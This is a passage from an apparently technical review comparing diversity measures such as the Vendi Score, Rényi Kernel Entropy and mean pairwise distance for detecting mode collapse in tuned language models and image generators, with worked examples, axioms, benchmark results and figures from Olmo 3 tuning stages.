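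Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, applied the measure to AI output. They asked several OpenAI systems for 30 images of Vienna each and recorded the main landmark in every image and in the text prompts that some systems wrote for themselves. The largest effective number was 6 when they ignored similarity and below 3.5 when they included it. Including similarity also changed which system ranked first at orders above about 1.5, from DALL·E 2 to the much newer GPT Image 1.5.

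Some of that drop comes from the similarity scale. Liu and colleagues derived similarities from the number of links between landmarks in a knowledge base, and even the least similar pairs scored 0.2. No landmark's ordinariness could fall below 0.2, so no system could have scored above 5, however many landmarks it drew. Text embeddings can cause the same problem, because unrelated texts often have similarity scores above zero.

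### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, use the similarities differently. They need only a sample of outputs and a kernel.

1. Sample $n$ outputs and put the similarity of every pair into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$.
2. Divide the matrix by $n$.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ of the result.
4. Compute the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues and convert it to an effective number:

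$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Each eigenvalue measures how much of the sample lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The kernel must be *positive semidefinite*, meaning it behaves like a dot product between vectors, so no eigenvalue is negative. The eigenvalues also sum to 1, because every output has a similarity of 1 to itself, so they can be treated as probabilities.

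When outputs fall into groups of identical responses, and the groups have no similarity to each other, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the sample, and the Vendi Score is the ordinary effective number at order 1. Partial similarity between groups shifts weight towards the larger eigenvalues. For example, eight responses in the proportions of the story example would include four lighthouses, two railway stations, a desert and a submarine. If these groups have no similarity to each other, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If lighthouse and submarine instead have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues become 0.587, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.038, and the score drops from 3.36 to 2.84.

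The eigenvalues depend on the whole pattern of similarities, whereas Leinster and Cobbold's number depends only on each outcome's average similarity. Friedman and Dieng show that this difference matters when outputs vary in several ways at once. The model that writes only lighthouse mysteries and desert comedies can again be compared with one that also writes lighthouse comedies and desert mysteries, where each model writes its kinds of story in equal numbers. Two stories score 1 if they share both setting and genre, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. Each story's mean similarity to its model's output is 0.5 for both models, so both have the same mean distance and a Leinster–Cobbold number of 2 at every order. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first model and 2.83 for the second.

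Friedman and Dieng found a real case of this disagreement among programs that generate molecules. Researchers in that field usually report one minus the mean similarity. That measure ranked a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical generator, among the most diverse programs tested, but the Vendi Score ranked it the least diverse. The model had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, but the clusters were so unlike each other that the average similarity stayed low. Average similarity fails in the same way when a language model's outputs collapse onto a few very different modes.

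The score also works on small sets of text. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions for the same photograph, measuring similarity by shared word sequences. Sets written by five different people averaged 4.88. Sets from a model that used beam search, which looks for the most probable texts, scored about 3.

A lower Vendi Score can have causes other than fewer or less balanced modes. In another test, two image generators each produced all 1,000 kinds of image in their training data. The effective number of kinds, calculated from a classifier's predictions, was 921 for the first generator, 949 for the second and 951 for the real data. Vendi Scores based on the same classifier were 747, 867 and 944, respectively. Unequal frequencies therefore explain only part of the shortfall. Blurred images may explain some of the rest, since an image with an ambiguous classification is partly similar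 to several kinds.

### Rényi Kernel Entropy and the number of modes

*Rényi Kernel Entropy* (RKE) applies Rényi entropy to the same eigenvalues. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2014), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, developed this kind of entropy as a way to avoid estimating a probability distribution first. Jalali, Li and Farnia (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Generative Models in Learning Multi-modal Distributions*, turned it into a test for generative models. They use order 2, where the sum of squared eigenvalues is simply the mean squared similarity of two samples:

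$$\text{RKE} = -\log \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')^2], \qquad \text{mode count} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')^2]}$$

It equals the reciprocal of the mean of the squared entries of $K$, so it can be computed without eigenvalues. For the story example, it is 2.36.

The meaning of RKE varies between papers. Jalali and colleagues use it for the logarithm, while *DAK-UCB* (2026), a paper on choosing which model should answer a prompt, uses it for the count. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) defines an RKE for every order above zero, and the order-1 RKE is the logarithm of the Vendi Score.

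Jalali and colleagues prove that the count approximates the number of modes under certain conditions. Their theorem covers a mixture of $m$ components in $d$ dimensions, where component $i$ has probability $\omega_i$, mean $\mu_i$ and a spread of at most $\sigma_i$ in every direction. The components must be *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The kernel is Gaussian,

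$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the width $\sigma$ sets how far apart two outputs can be and still count as similar. Then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[k^2] - \sum_{i,j} \omega_i\,\omega_j\, e^{-\lVert \mu_i-\mu_j \rVert^2/\sigma^2}\right| \le \sqrt{\sum_i 8\,\omega_i\left(1 - \left(1+\tfrac{2\sigma_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-d/2}\right)}$$

If the means lie many kernel widths apart, every term in the sum with $i \ne j$ is close to zero, which leaves $\sum_i \omega_i^2$, the collision probability of the modes. If each mode is also narrow compared with the kernel, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the count is close to the effective number of modes at order 2, which equals $m$ only if the modes are equally likely.

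The kernel must therefore be much wider than a mode and much narrower than the gaps between modes. The bound guarantees an error below 0.1 in $\mathbb{E}[k^2]$ only if the kernel is about 28 times as wide as the typical distance from an output to the centre of its mode, and an error of 0.1 is still enough to make ten modes look like five. The actual error can be far smaller. For well-separated round normal modes, Jalali and colleagues' exact formula shows that a kernel four times as wide as that distance inflates the mode count by at most 13%.

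They first experimented on artificial two-dimensional datasets of 8 or 25 clusters. They trained four image-style generators on each dataset and compared the counts with plots of the generated points.

| Generator | Count, 8 clusters | Count, 25 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN design | 1.11 | 3.97 |
| LSGAN | 3.30 | 2.10 |
| WGAN with weight clipping | 8.80 | 26.49 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 8.93 | 25.17 |

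The two WGANs covered all the clusters, and the other two generators had collapsed. Points scattered within and between the clusters would raise the counts above 8 and 25.

They then scored generators of realistic images. The real photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, had a count of 1,824, and the generators' counts ranged from 106 to 1,408. The real images in CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, had a count of 39.6. The count therefore does not match the number of labelled categories in real data, but every generator had a lower count than its training data.

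### Two modes against twenty

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice among these measures can matter. Suppose a base model gives 20 equally likely answers, any two of which have a similarity of 0.5, and a tuned model gives two equally likely answers with a similarity of 0.

Two samples from the tuned model match half the time, so their mean similarity is 0.5 and their mean distance is 0.5. Two samples from the base model match one time in twenty, so their mean similarity is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$ and their mean distance is 0.475. The other measures follow from the same numbers.

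| Measure | Tuned model, 2 modes | Base model, 20 modes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Leinster–Cobbold number, any order | 2 | 1.90 |
| RKE mode count | 2 | 3.48 |
| Vendi Score | 2 | 8.09 |
| Effective number, ignoring similarity | 2 | 20 |

Mean distance and Leinster and Cobbold's number are both slightly higher for the collapsed model. Changing the order of Leinster and Cobbold's number doesn't affect this, because each model's answers are all equally ordinary, so every kind of average gives the same result. The RKE count and the Vendi Score are higher for the base model.

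The base model's eigenvalues explain the difference. One is 0.525 and reflects what all 20 answers have in common, such as topic or format. The other 19 are 0.025 each and reflect how the answers differ. Shannon entropy gives these small eigenvalues substantial weight, but squaring nearly eliminates their contribution.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to other orders in the same way that Rényi entropy extends Shannon entropy. The order matters here as well. The base model scores 20 at order 0, 8.09 at order 1, 3.48 at order 2 and 1.90 at order infinity, where it is again below the tuned model's 2. *Cousins* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they are more sensitive to rare items, and order infinity for detecting duplicates.

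Each of these measures ranks the tuned model higher if its two answers are unrelated and the base model's 20 are similar enough to each other. The similarity must exceed 0.47 for mean distance and the Leinster–Cobbold number, 0.69 for the RKE count and about 0.88 for the Vendi Score. This ranking can be right, since twenty answers with a similarity of 0.95 may be twenty versions of one idea. But Hoche and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.91 between answers that differed in a key fact, which is above all of these thresholds. With such an embedding, even the Vendi Score could fail to detect the loss of many different answers if the remaining ones happened to lie far apart.

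### From variance to entropy by changing the kernel

At order 2, variance and entropy differ only in the kernel $k$ used in $1/\mathbb{E}[k]$. An exact-match kernel, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, gives the ordinary effective number. A cosine kernel on embeddings of length 1 gives $1/(1 - \text{Var})$, which ranks models in the same order as variance.

RKE replaces $k$ with $k^2$. Rezaei, Farnia and Li (2024) note in *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* that the square of a kernel is itself a kernel, and that with exact matching RKE becomes the ordinary Rényi entropy of order 2. The RKE count is therefore a Leinster–Cobbold number with a stricter similarity score. Squaring leaves similarities of 0 and 1 unchanged but reduces 0.5 to 0.25, which is why the 20 answers came out ahead. One can also describe the count as a function of variance in a larger space, where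 the dot product of two outputs is the square of the original one.

A Gaussian kernel can range between the two extremes, depending on its width $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is large compared with all the distances, $k$ is approximately $1 - \lVert x-y \rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[k]$ is approximately $1 - \text{Var}/\sigma^2$, so the ranking depends on variance. When $\sigma$ is much smaller than the distance between any two different answers, only exact matches count.

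Comparing two modes with twenty shows the change. The embeddings have length 1, and the cosine similarity between different answers is still 0 for the tuned model and 0.5 for the base model, so the distances between them are 1.41 and 1, respectively. Each cell gives the tuned model's score, then the base model's.

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Leinster–Cobbold, order 2 | RKE mode count | Vendi Score |
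|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.031 / 1.030 | 1.062 / 1.061 | 1.15 / 1.24 |
| 1 | 1.46 / 1.60 | 1.76 / 2.50 | 1.87 / 5.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 / 5.60 | 2.00 / 14.8 | 2.00 / 18.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 / 19.9 | 2.00 / 20.0 | 2.00 / 20.0 |

At order 2, the Leinster–Cobbold number is higher for the collapsed model whenever the kernel width is above 2.18. The RKE count is also higher for that model, but only above 3.08, because RKE squares the kernel, and squaring a Gaussian kernel is equivalent to dividing its width by $\sqrt{2}$. At a width of 0.25, all three measures nearly recover the true numbers of modes.

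A kernel can be too narrow. In this example, every output in a mode has the same embedding, but real outputs vary in wording, and with a very narrow kernel each wording counts as a new mode. For continuous data, Jalali and colleagues prove that RKE grows without limit as the width shrinks. They also prove that, once a term that depends only on the width and the number of dimensions is removed, RKE approaches the order-2 Rényi entropy of the probability density.

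Choosing a width is therefore much like choosing how fine the classes should be. Leinster and Cobbold suggest $Z_{ij} = e^{-u d_{ij}}$ for turning a distance into a similarity, describe $u$ as a choice of perspective, and recommend plotting diversity against both $u$ and the order. Jalali and colleagues used the smallest width at which the score varied little between samples. This keeps the estimates stable but doesn't take into account which differences matter to a reader. To check whether a width reflects those differences, a researcher can label some pairs of outputs by hand and look for a width at which equivalent pairs score near 1 and different pairs near 0. If no width does both, the embedding is unsuitable for the task. The width must be the same for both models, since fitting it separately to each could hide the collapse.

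### Why a score is not a count

Two equally likely answers have an effective number of 2 only if their similarity is 0, so an effective number of 1.75 does not mean that a model has fewer than two answers.

| Similarity of two equal modes | Leinster–Cobbold number | RKE mode count | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.38 |

Greater variation within modes raises the Vendi Score. When Friedman and Dieng kept five clusters on a line and made each one wider, the score rose from five to seven. A tuned model that stopped producing one idea but varied its wording more could therefore keep the same score.

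Background similarity shared by all outputs narrows the range of these scores, as it does for mean distance. If every pair of different answers has a similarity of 0.7, a fall from 100 equally likely answers to 10 lowers the RKE count only from 2.02 to 1.85. The Vendi Score falls from 7.2 to 3.2, which is easier to detect but still far from tenfold. A score is therefore most useful when compared with a reference score computed using the same embedding and kernel.

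Cosine kernels can also mislead because cosines can be negative. If a model gives two equally likely answers whose embeddings point in exactly opposite directions, their cosine similarity is −1 and their mean pairwise distance is 1, twice its value for two unrelated answers. But the Vendi Score and the RKE count are both 1, as if there were a single answer. This happens because the eigenvalues measure spread along each line through the origin, and opposite vectors lie on the same line. The RKE count can also be computed from squared similarities, which are the same for −1 and 1. The Leinster–Cobbold number at order 2 would be infinite, which is one reason its definition rules out negative similarities. A Gaussian kernel avoids the problem because it is never negative.

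The measures also do not measure quality. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can have a high Vendi Score. In tests on CIFAR-10, Jalali and colleagues found nearly equal mode counts for two older generators, 10.6 and 10.2. A second score, which compares a generator's modes with those of the real data, showed much less overlap for the first generator.

### Scores from small samples

Neither the Vendi Score nor the usual RKE estimate can exceed the number of outputs in the sample, so 16 responses can never score above 16. Partial similarity between answers lowers the maximum further. The base model with 20 answers has a true Vendi Score of 8.09, but even 16 responses that all gave different answers would score only 7.1.

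For RKE, much of the error comes from self-pairs, as it does for collision probability. With 16 responses from the base model, the average estimate of $\mathbb{E}[k^2]$ is 0.332 instead of 0.2875, which corresponds to a count of 3.0 instead of 3.5. Leaving out the self-pairs again removes the bias:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j)^2$$

The Vendi Score isn't an average over pairs, so this correction doesn't apply to it.

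The bias shrinks as the sample grows, but more varied outputs need a larger sample. Jalali and colleagues found that about 2,000 images were enough to estimate the counts for three ImageNet generators, which ranged from 106 to 153. The real photographs had a count of 1,824, and in a sample of 2,000 images, self-pairs alone would lower the estimate to about 950.

How quickly the Vendi Score converges as samples are added also depends on the kernel. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in the underlying entropy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that with a Gaussian kernel on ImageNet, the score was still growing at a significant rate at 20,000 images. The paper distinguishes finite-dimensional kernels from infinite-dimensional ones. A cosine kernel has as many dimensions as the embedding, which limits the number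 of nonzero eigenvalues. A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, so new samples can keep adding small eigenvalues. The paper proposes a *truncated* Vendi Score, which cuts off the list of eigenvalues after the first $t$. It converges for both types of kernel and equals the original score when the kernel has no more than $t$ dimensions.

Computing time is rarely a concern with a few hundred responses per prompt, but it can be with very large samples. Ospanov, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* that computing RKE for $n$ responses takes a number of operations proportional to $n^2$, while computing the Vendi Score at any other order takes at least as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. They offer an approximation whose computing time grows only in proportion to $n$.

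Comparing a base and a tuned model on 16 responses per prompt involves far smaller samples than the ImageNet tests. With so few responses, the Vendi Score understates a collapse, much as the plug-in Shannon entropy does. The RKE count without self-pairs is safer, provided the researcher averages $\mathbb{E}[k^2]$ over prompts before taking the reciprocal.

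## Controlled tests of which measures notice lost modes

Researchers can test a diversity measure on collections whose modes they chose themselves, so they know the right ranking in advance. *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) does this with sixteen points in a unit square. If four points sit on each corner, the mean pairwise distance is 0.91, the maximum possible. If the points are spread evenly over the square, it is only 0.71.

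A fifth of the pairs in the corner arrangement are duplicates at distance 0, but the other pairs are 1.14 apart on average, 59% farther than in the even arrangement, so the mean over all pairs is still higher. Putting eight points on each of two opposite corners leaves only two modes, yet the mean distance is 0.75, which is also higher than in the even arrangement.

Entropy over exact positions gives the expected ranking, but measures that use a kernel do so only if the kernel is narrow enough. The figures below use a Gaussian kernel and a four-by-four grid for the even arrangement.

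| Measure | Four corners | Even grid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Shannon entropy over positions (bits) | 2 | 4 |
| RKE mode count, kernel width 0.2 | 4.0 | 13.4 |
| Vendi Score, kernel width 0.2 | 4.0 | 14.5 |
| RKE mode count, kernel width 1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Vendi Score, kernel width 1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

With a kernel as wide as the square, the RKE count and the Vendi Score give the same wrong ranking as mean distance. The RKE ranking flips at a kernel width of about 0.46.

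The mistake matters even more when the measure is a training target. Mironov and Prokhorenkova note that maximising mean distance pushes every point to the edge of the space and leaves the middle empty.

### Three axioms

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for scoring a collection with a fixed number of items.

- *Monotonicity*: if some distances between items grow and none shrink, the score must rise.
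- *Uniqueness*: replacing a duplicate with an item that matches nothing else in the collection must raise the score.
- *Continuity*: a tiny change in the distances must not make the score jump.

None of the 14 existing measures they examined meets all three.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | yes | no | yes |
| Rényi Kernel Entropy | yes | no | yes |
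| Leinster–Cobbold number | yes | no | yes |
| Vendi Score | no | no | yes |
| Largest distance between any two items | no | no | yes |
| Smallest distance between any two items | no | no | yes |
| Share of items that are distinct | no | yes | no |

Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2023) likewise concluded in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* that neither average pairwise dissimilarity nor the Vendi Score has every guarantee an axiomatic approach requires. They also object that such measures capture diversity at only one resolution.

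By this count mean distance, which meets monotonicity and continuity, does as well as RKE and better than the Vendi Score. But it fails uniqueness, which is the axiom closest to mode collapse because a model that drops a mode replaces those responses with more copies of answers it already gives. Mironov and Prokhorenkova did not examine ordinary entropy over exact answers. Both Shannon entropy and collision entropy meet the uniqueness axiom, because turning a duplicate into a new answer splits a group, which always raises them. They fail monotonicity because they ignore distance, and continuity because the slightest change to a duplicate makes it a new answer.

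The axioms are an imperfect standard for detecting collapse. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that if a measure meets both uniqueness and continuity, its score cannot depend on which items have duplicates. Sixteen responses split evenly among four answers must then score the same as sixteen split 13, 1, 1 and 1. They find this reasonable because they equate diversity with coverage, or how much of the space the items reach. But the second sample has an entropy of 0.99 bits, compared with 2 bits for the first, and a model that gives one answer thirteen times out of sixteen has largely collapsed.

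They also constructed two measures that meet all three axioms. One finds the largest product of distances among any two items, then among any three, and so on, and adds up the results. Both are NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast for large collections, but with sixteen responses a computer could check all 65,536 subsets. Neither measure responds when the split of responses changes from 4, 4, 4 and 4 to 13, 1, 1 and 1, which is still a problem for anyone looking for collapse.

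### Where the entropy-type measures go wrong

The Vendi Score can fall when an item moves away from all the others. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's example, three points lie on a circle, with gaps of 0.6 and 1.4 radians (about 34° and 80°) between neighbours, and the kernel is the cosine of the angle between points. Moving the third point 0.1 radians further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The score treats opposite directions as the same, and the first and third points are already more than 90° apart, so moving them further apart makes them more similar under this measure.

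The Vendi Score can also rise as outputs become more alike when no cosines are negative. Suppose a model writes a sea story, a mystery and a sea mystery. The sea mystery has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others, and they have a similarity of 0 to each other. The Vendi Score is 1.93. If the similarity between the sea story and the mystery increases to 0.3, the score rises to 2.07. At first the sea mystery is almost exactly a blend of the other two, so the three stories vary in little more than two directions. When the other two become more alike, the sea mystery is less fully a blend of them, and the third direction contributes more to the score.

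RKE can rise when one item becomes a duplicate of another. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place three points on a circle with gaps of 1.1 and 0.4 radians, then move the middle point onto its nearer neighbour. This leaves two distinct items instead of three, but RKE rises from 0.564 to 0.584, or from 1.76 to 1.79 as a mode count. The middle point's similarity to the nearer neighbour was already 0.92, so the move increases it only slightly, while its similarity to the other point drops from 0.45 to 0.07. The Leinster–Cobbold number also rises in this example, at every order they tried from 0 to 100.

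As in the square, greater distance outweighs lost variety, though on a much smaller scale. The result depends on the kernel. With a very narrow Gaussian kernel, all three original points count as unrelated, so merging two of them lowers the RKE count from 3 to 1.8.

### Testing variety, balance and disparity separately

Andy Stirling's 2007 framework separates three aspects of diversity that these examples mix together. *Variety* is the number of categories, *balance* is how evenly items are divided among them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, use the framework to organise the many measures in their field. Mode collapse is a loss of variety or balance. When tuning leaves only the film ratings 1 and 10, variety falls but disparity rises.

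*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, by Su, Wegmann and colleagues, tests 21 measures on the three components. For each component, the researchers built five datasets that differ only in that component. Every dataset has 10,000 items in categories that belong to broader groups.

- For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50, always in 10 groups.
- For balance, 50 categories go from equal shares to a split in which one category has half the items and the next four have 30%.
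- For disparity, the same number of categories, 50, spreads over 10 groups at first and 50 at the end.

The tests used simulated points and real text. In the simulated data, each category is a tight cluster, and clusters in the same group lie close together. The real text consists of single sentences from Wikipedia, with article topics as categories and broader domains as groups.

The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the true order of the five datasets and the order a measure gives them, averaged over five random versions. A perfect order scores 1, a reversed order scores −1, and an order with one neighbouring pair swapped scores 0.9.

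The measures had no access to the category labels, so the benchmark does not test entropy over the true categories. That entropy would order the variety and balance datasets perfectly, but it would not change with disparity, because no category gains or loses items. The closest measure in the benchmark is Bins Entropy, which flattens the embeddings onto a plane, divides the plane into 25 cells and takes the entropy over cells. Even on the simulated data, it did not reliably reach 0.9 on all three components. Three of the five variety datasets have more than 25 categories, so the cells were too coarse to distinguish them.

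### A correct order can hide a weak response

Rank correlation ignores how much a score changes, which matters in the simulated data. By construction, categories in the same group have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. The scores below assume that categories in different groups have a similarity of exactly 0, since the actual value is close to 0.

| Measure | 10 categories in 10 groups | 50 categories in 10 groups | 50 categories in 50 groups |
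|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy over categories (bits) | 3.32 | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.980 |
| RKE mode count | 10 | 10.6 | 50 |
| Vendi Score | 10 | 12.0 | 50 |

Going from 50 categories to 10 lowers the mean distance by only 0.003, so slight random variation could misorder the datasets. A change in disparity that loses no categories moves the mean distance 25 times as much. The Vendi Score and RKE handle the loss only slightly better, since a fivefold reduction in categories lowers the Vendi Score from 12 to 10. All three measures mainly count groups. If the categories are the modes that matter, a cosine kernel is too wide for this data, even for a measure that ranks the datasets perfectly.

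As a follow-up, the same researchers and one more colleague released a software tool for these measures (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026, *emb-diversity*). They tested it on recordings of 327 sentences shared equally among two to five speakers, using embeddings that represent the voice.

| Number of speakers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.640 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 0.774 | 20.7 |
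| 4 | 0.805 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 0.817 | 26.5 |

The Vendi Score and the mean distance both rise with the number of speakers and then level off. Going from five speakers to two cuts the Vendi Score by 52% and the mean distance by 22%. Both measures also reflect differences among one person's recordings, so neither is a count of speakers.

They also mixed 1,000 lines of text from one to four sources. Mean distance rose from 0.812 to 0.952 and the Vendi Score from 90 to 203. But they added the sources in order of how varied each one was, and the last, from YouTube, had a Vendi Score of 193 by itself, so the number of sources explains only part of the increase.

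### Results on simulated data and Wikipedia

Su, Wegmann and colleagues repeated the simulated test with vectors of five lengths, from 256 to 4,096 dimensions. They counted a measure as reliable if its correlation was at least 0.9 on all three components and varied little between runs. The main Wikipedia results use MiniLM, a small embedding model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

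| Measure | Simulated data | Wikipedia, mean of the three components |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | reliable at all five lengths | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | not reliable at 384 dimensions | 0.85 |
| Vendi Score | perfect at all five lengths | 0.77 |
| Rényi Kernel Entropy | reliable at all five lengths | at most 0.77 |
| Mean pairwise distance | reliable at three of the five | about half its simulated value |

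Graph Entropy, the Vendi Score and RKE consistently outperformed mean distance on both kinds of data. On Wikipedia, mean distance was weak on variety and balance, the two components that matter for mode collapse. Graph Entropy scored 0.80 on disparity, so it must average about 0.92 on variety and balance.

Nearly every measure performed worse on real text. One of the researchers read 750 of the sentences and judged that 17.9% had no clear connection to their topic. For instance, a sentence about where an engineer studied came from an article filed under prisons. The error rate was similar across the levels of each component, so the errors probably weakened the correlations without favouring one end of the scale.

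Su, Wegmann and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. They recommend Graph Entropy first and the Vendi Score second for someone with no particular component in mind.

Cluster Inertia, which is a variance, beat the Vendi Score on real text by 0.85 to 0.77, so the results do not show that entropy is better than variance. Cluster Inertia divides the items into 200 clusters and adds up the squared distances from each item to the centre of its cluster. With more topics, there are fewer clusters for each, so items tend to lie further from their centres. The measure therefore captures variance within small regions, and large gaps between distant modes do not increase it.

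Graph Entropy is calculated from the distances between items, not from how often each mode occurs. For each item, it divides the distances to all other items by their total and takes the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares, then adds up these entropies over all items. An item scores highly if it is about equally far from all the others. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves the score unchanged, so the measure fails the monotonicity axiom, but this insensitivity to scale can help in detecting collapse. In the comparison between two unrelated modes and twenty modes with a similarity of 0.5, Graph Entropy ranks the twenty higher, and would do so at any similarity below 1.

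Graph Entropy's weakness is its very narrow range. In the test that mixed text sources, it scored 6,898.4 with one source, 6,897.5 with two, and 6,902.2 with four. The maximum for 1,000 items is about 6,907, so even the lowest score was within 0.14% of it.

For variety alone, Su, Wegmann and colleagues recommend two other measures. MST Dispersion is the total length of the shortest network connecting all the items, and Chamfer Distance is the mean distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. Chamfer Distance scored 0.82 on Wikipedia, but it is unsuitable for short answers because it is zero whenever every answer in a sample appears at least twice, however many different answers the sample contains. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that an equivalent measure gives a higher score to fifteen points piled in one corner of a square and one point elsewhere than to eight pairs spread over the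 square. Exact duplicates are rare among 10,000 Wikipedia sentences but common when a model answers the same question sixteen times.

### The case for mean pairwise distance

Mean pairwise distance also did better with other embedding models. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger model, it was reasonable on both variety and balance. With a third model, E5, it was strong on balance but still weak on variety. But Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity fell from 0.80 to 0.50 with Qwen3. The advice from Su, Wegmann and colleagues therefore depends partly on the choice of embedding. They base it on MiniLM because the other two models are optimised for search and ranking, where distances need not reflect similarity of meaning.

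Mean distance doesn't require a classifier, which could split one answer into two classes, or a choice of kernel width. Unlike the Vendi Score, it always rises when items move apart. It is also fast, taking about ten seconds for 10,000 items. The Vendi Score took only 3% of that time in the benchmark, but speed doesn't matter for sixteen responses.

The best argument for using mean distance is that it reflects how different the modes are. Suppose a base model chooses evenly among four unrelated story settings, and a tuned model chooses evenly among four coastal ones, any two of which have a similarity of 0.8. Entropy over settings is 2 bits for both models, but mean distance falls from 0.75 to 0.15, and a reader would probably agree that something had been lost. This is a loss of disparity, which entropy over classes cannot detect unless the classes are coarser. Mean distance is therefore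 worth reporting to show how far apart the answers are, alongside a measure of how many there are.

### From 10,000 sentences to sixteen responses

The benchmark's datasets resemble a training corpus more than a set of answers to one prompt. Each has at least 10 categories, whereas a tuned model might go from four answers to one. The categories are subjects as different as anthropology and materials science. Answers to one prompt share a subject, so their embeddings lie closer together and the differences that matter are finer. The items are single sentences, and Su, Wegmann and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for paragraphs or longer texts.

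Sample size also affects how well these measures work. With 10,000 items, every category appears and chance hardly affects the scores. Sixteen random items drawn from 50 equally common categories would cover 13.8 of them on average, and sixteen drawn from 10 categories would cover 8.1. The fivefold difference in the number of categories therefore shrinks to 1.7-fold in the samples, before any measure is applied. Cluster Inertia with 200 clusters cannot be used on 16 or even 50 responses, because there would be more clusters than responses. Graph Entropy grows with the number of items, so comparing two models requires equal sample sizes.

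The benchmark's most important gap is that it changes only one component at a time. None of its datasets has fewer categories that are also further apart, which is the case where mean distance is most misleading. The points in the square combine both changes, but they are not text. A researcher who has labelled a few hundred responses to one prompt can run the missing test by keeping only the responses from the two modes that are furthest apart, drawing samples of sixteen from the full and reduced sets, and checking which measures fall.

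## What the measures report on tuned models

Most studies of tuned models report either distances or entropies, so few can show whether the two disagree. In studies that report both, the two usually fall together. In a few cases they disagree, but not because tuning has left a handful of answers that are far apart.

### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Karouzos and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks after each stage of tuning. The tasks included summaries, computer code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. From the same 16 responses to each prompt, they calculated the mean pairwise cosine distance, the Vendi Score and a lexical measure that counts distinct word sequences. They removed the models' reasoning first, so the scores describe only the final answers.

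Olmo 3 has three lines of tuned models. The Think line goes through SFT on solutions from two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards that a program can check. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after SFT and adds a second round of SFT on broader data, followed by its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

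The paper gives results for each task, and averaging them over the 15 tasks produces these figures.

| Model | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.323 | 3.45 |
| Think after SFT | 0.120 | 1.84 |
| Think after DPO | 0.104 | 1.74 |
| Think, final | 0.117 | 1.82 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.190 | 2.33 |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.119 | 1.83 |
| Instruct, final | 0.107 | 1.75 |

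The two averages move in the same direction at every step, including the steps where variety partly recovers. Both final models also score lower than the base model on both measures in all 15 tasks, so mean distance alone would have been enough to detect this collapse.

In the Think line, SFT removed 62% of the base model's mean distance and DPO another 4%, then reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38%, DPO 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's distance on average. The 38% is measured against the base model, but Instruct training began from the Think model after SFT. Relative to that model, the second round of SFT increased variety, restoring a median of 40% of what the first round had removed. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the broader data explains the recovery but acknowledge that retraining an already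 collapsed model may have played a part.

The agreement between distance and the Vendi Score is weaker evidence than it looks, because both are computed from the same cosine similarities. Karouzos and colleagues describe this agreement as expected, not as independent confirmation. Neither measure counts the distinct answers a model gives.

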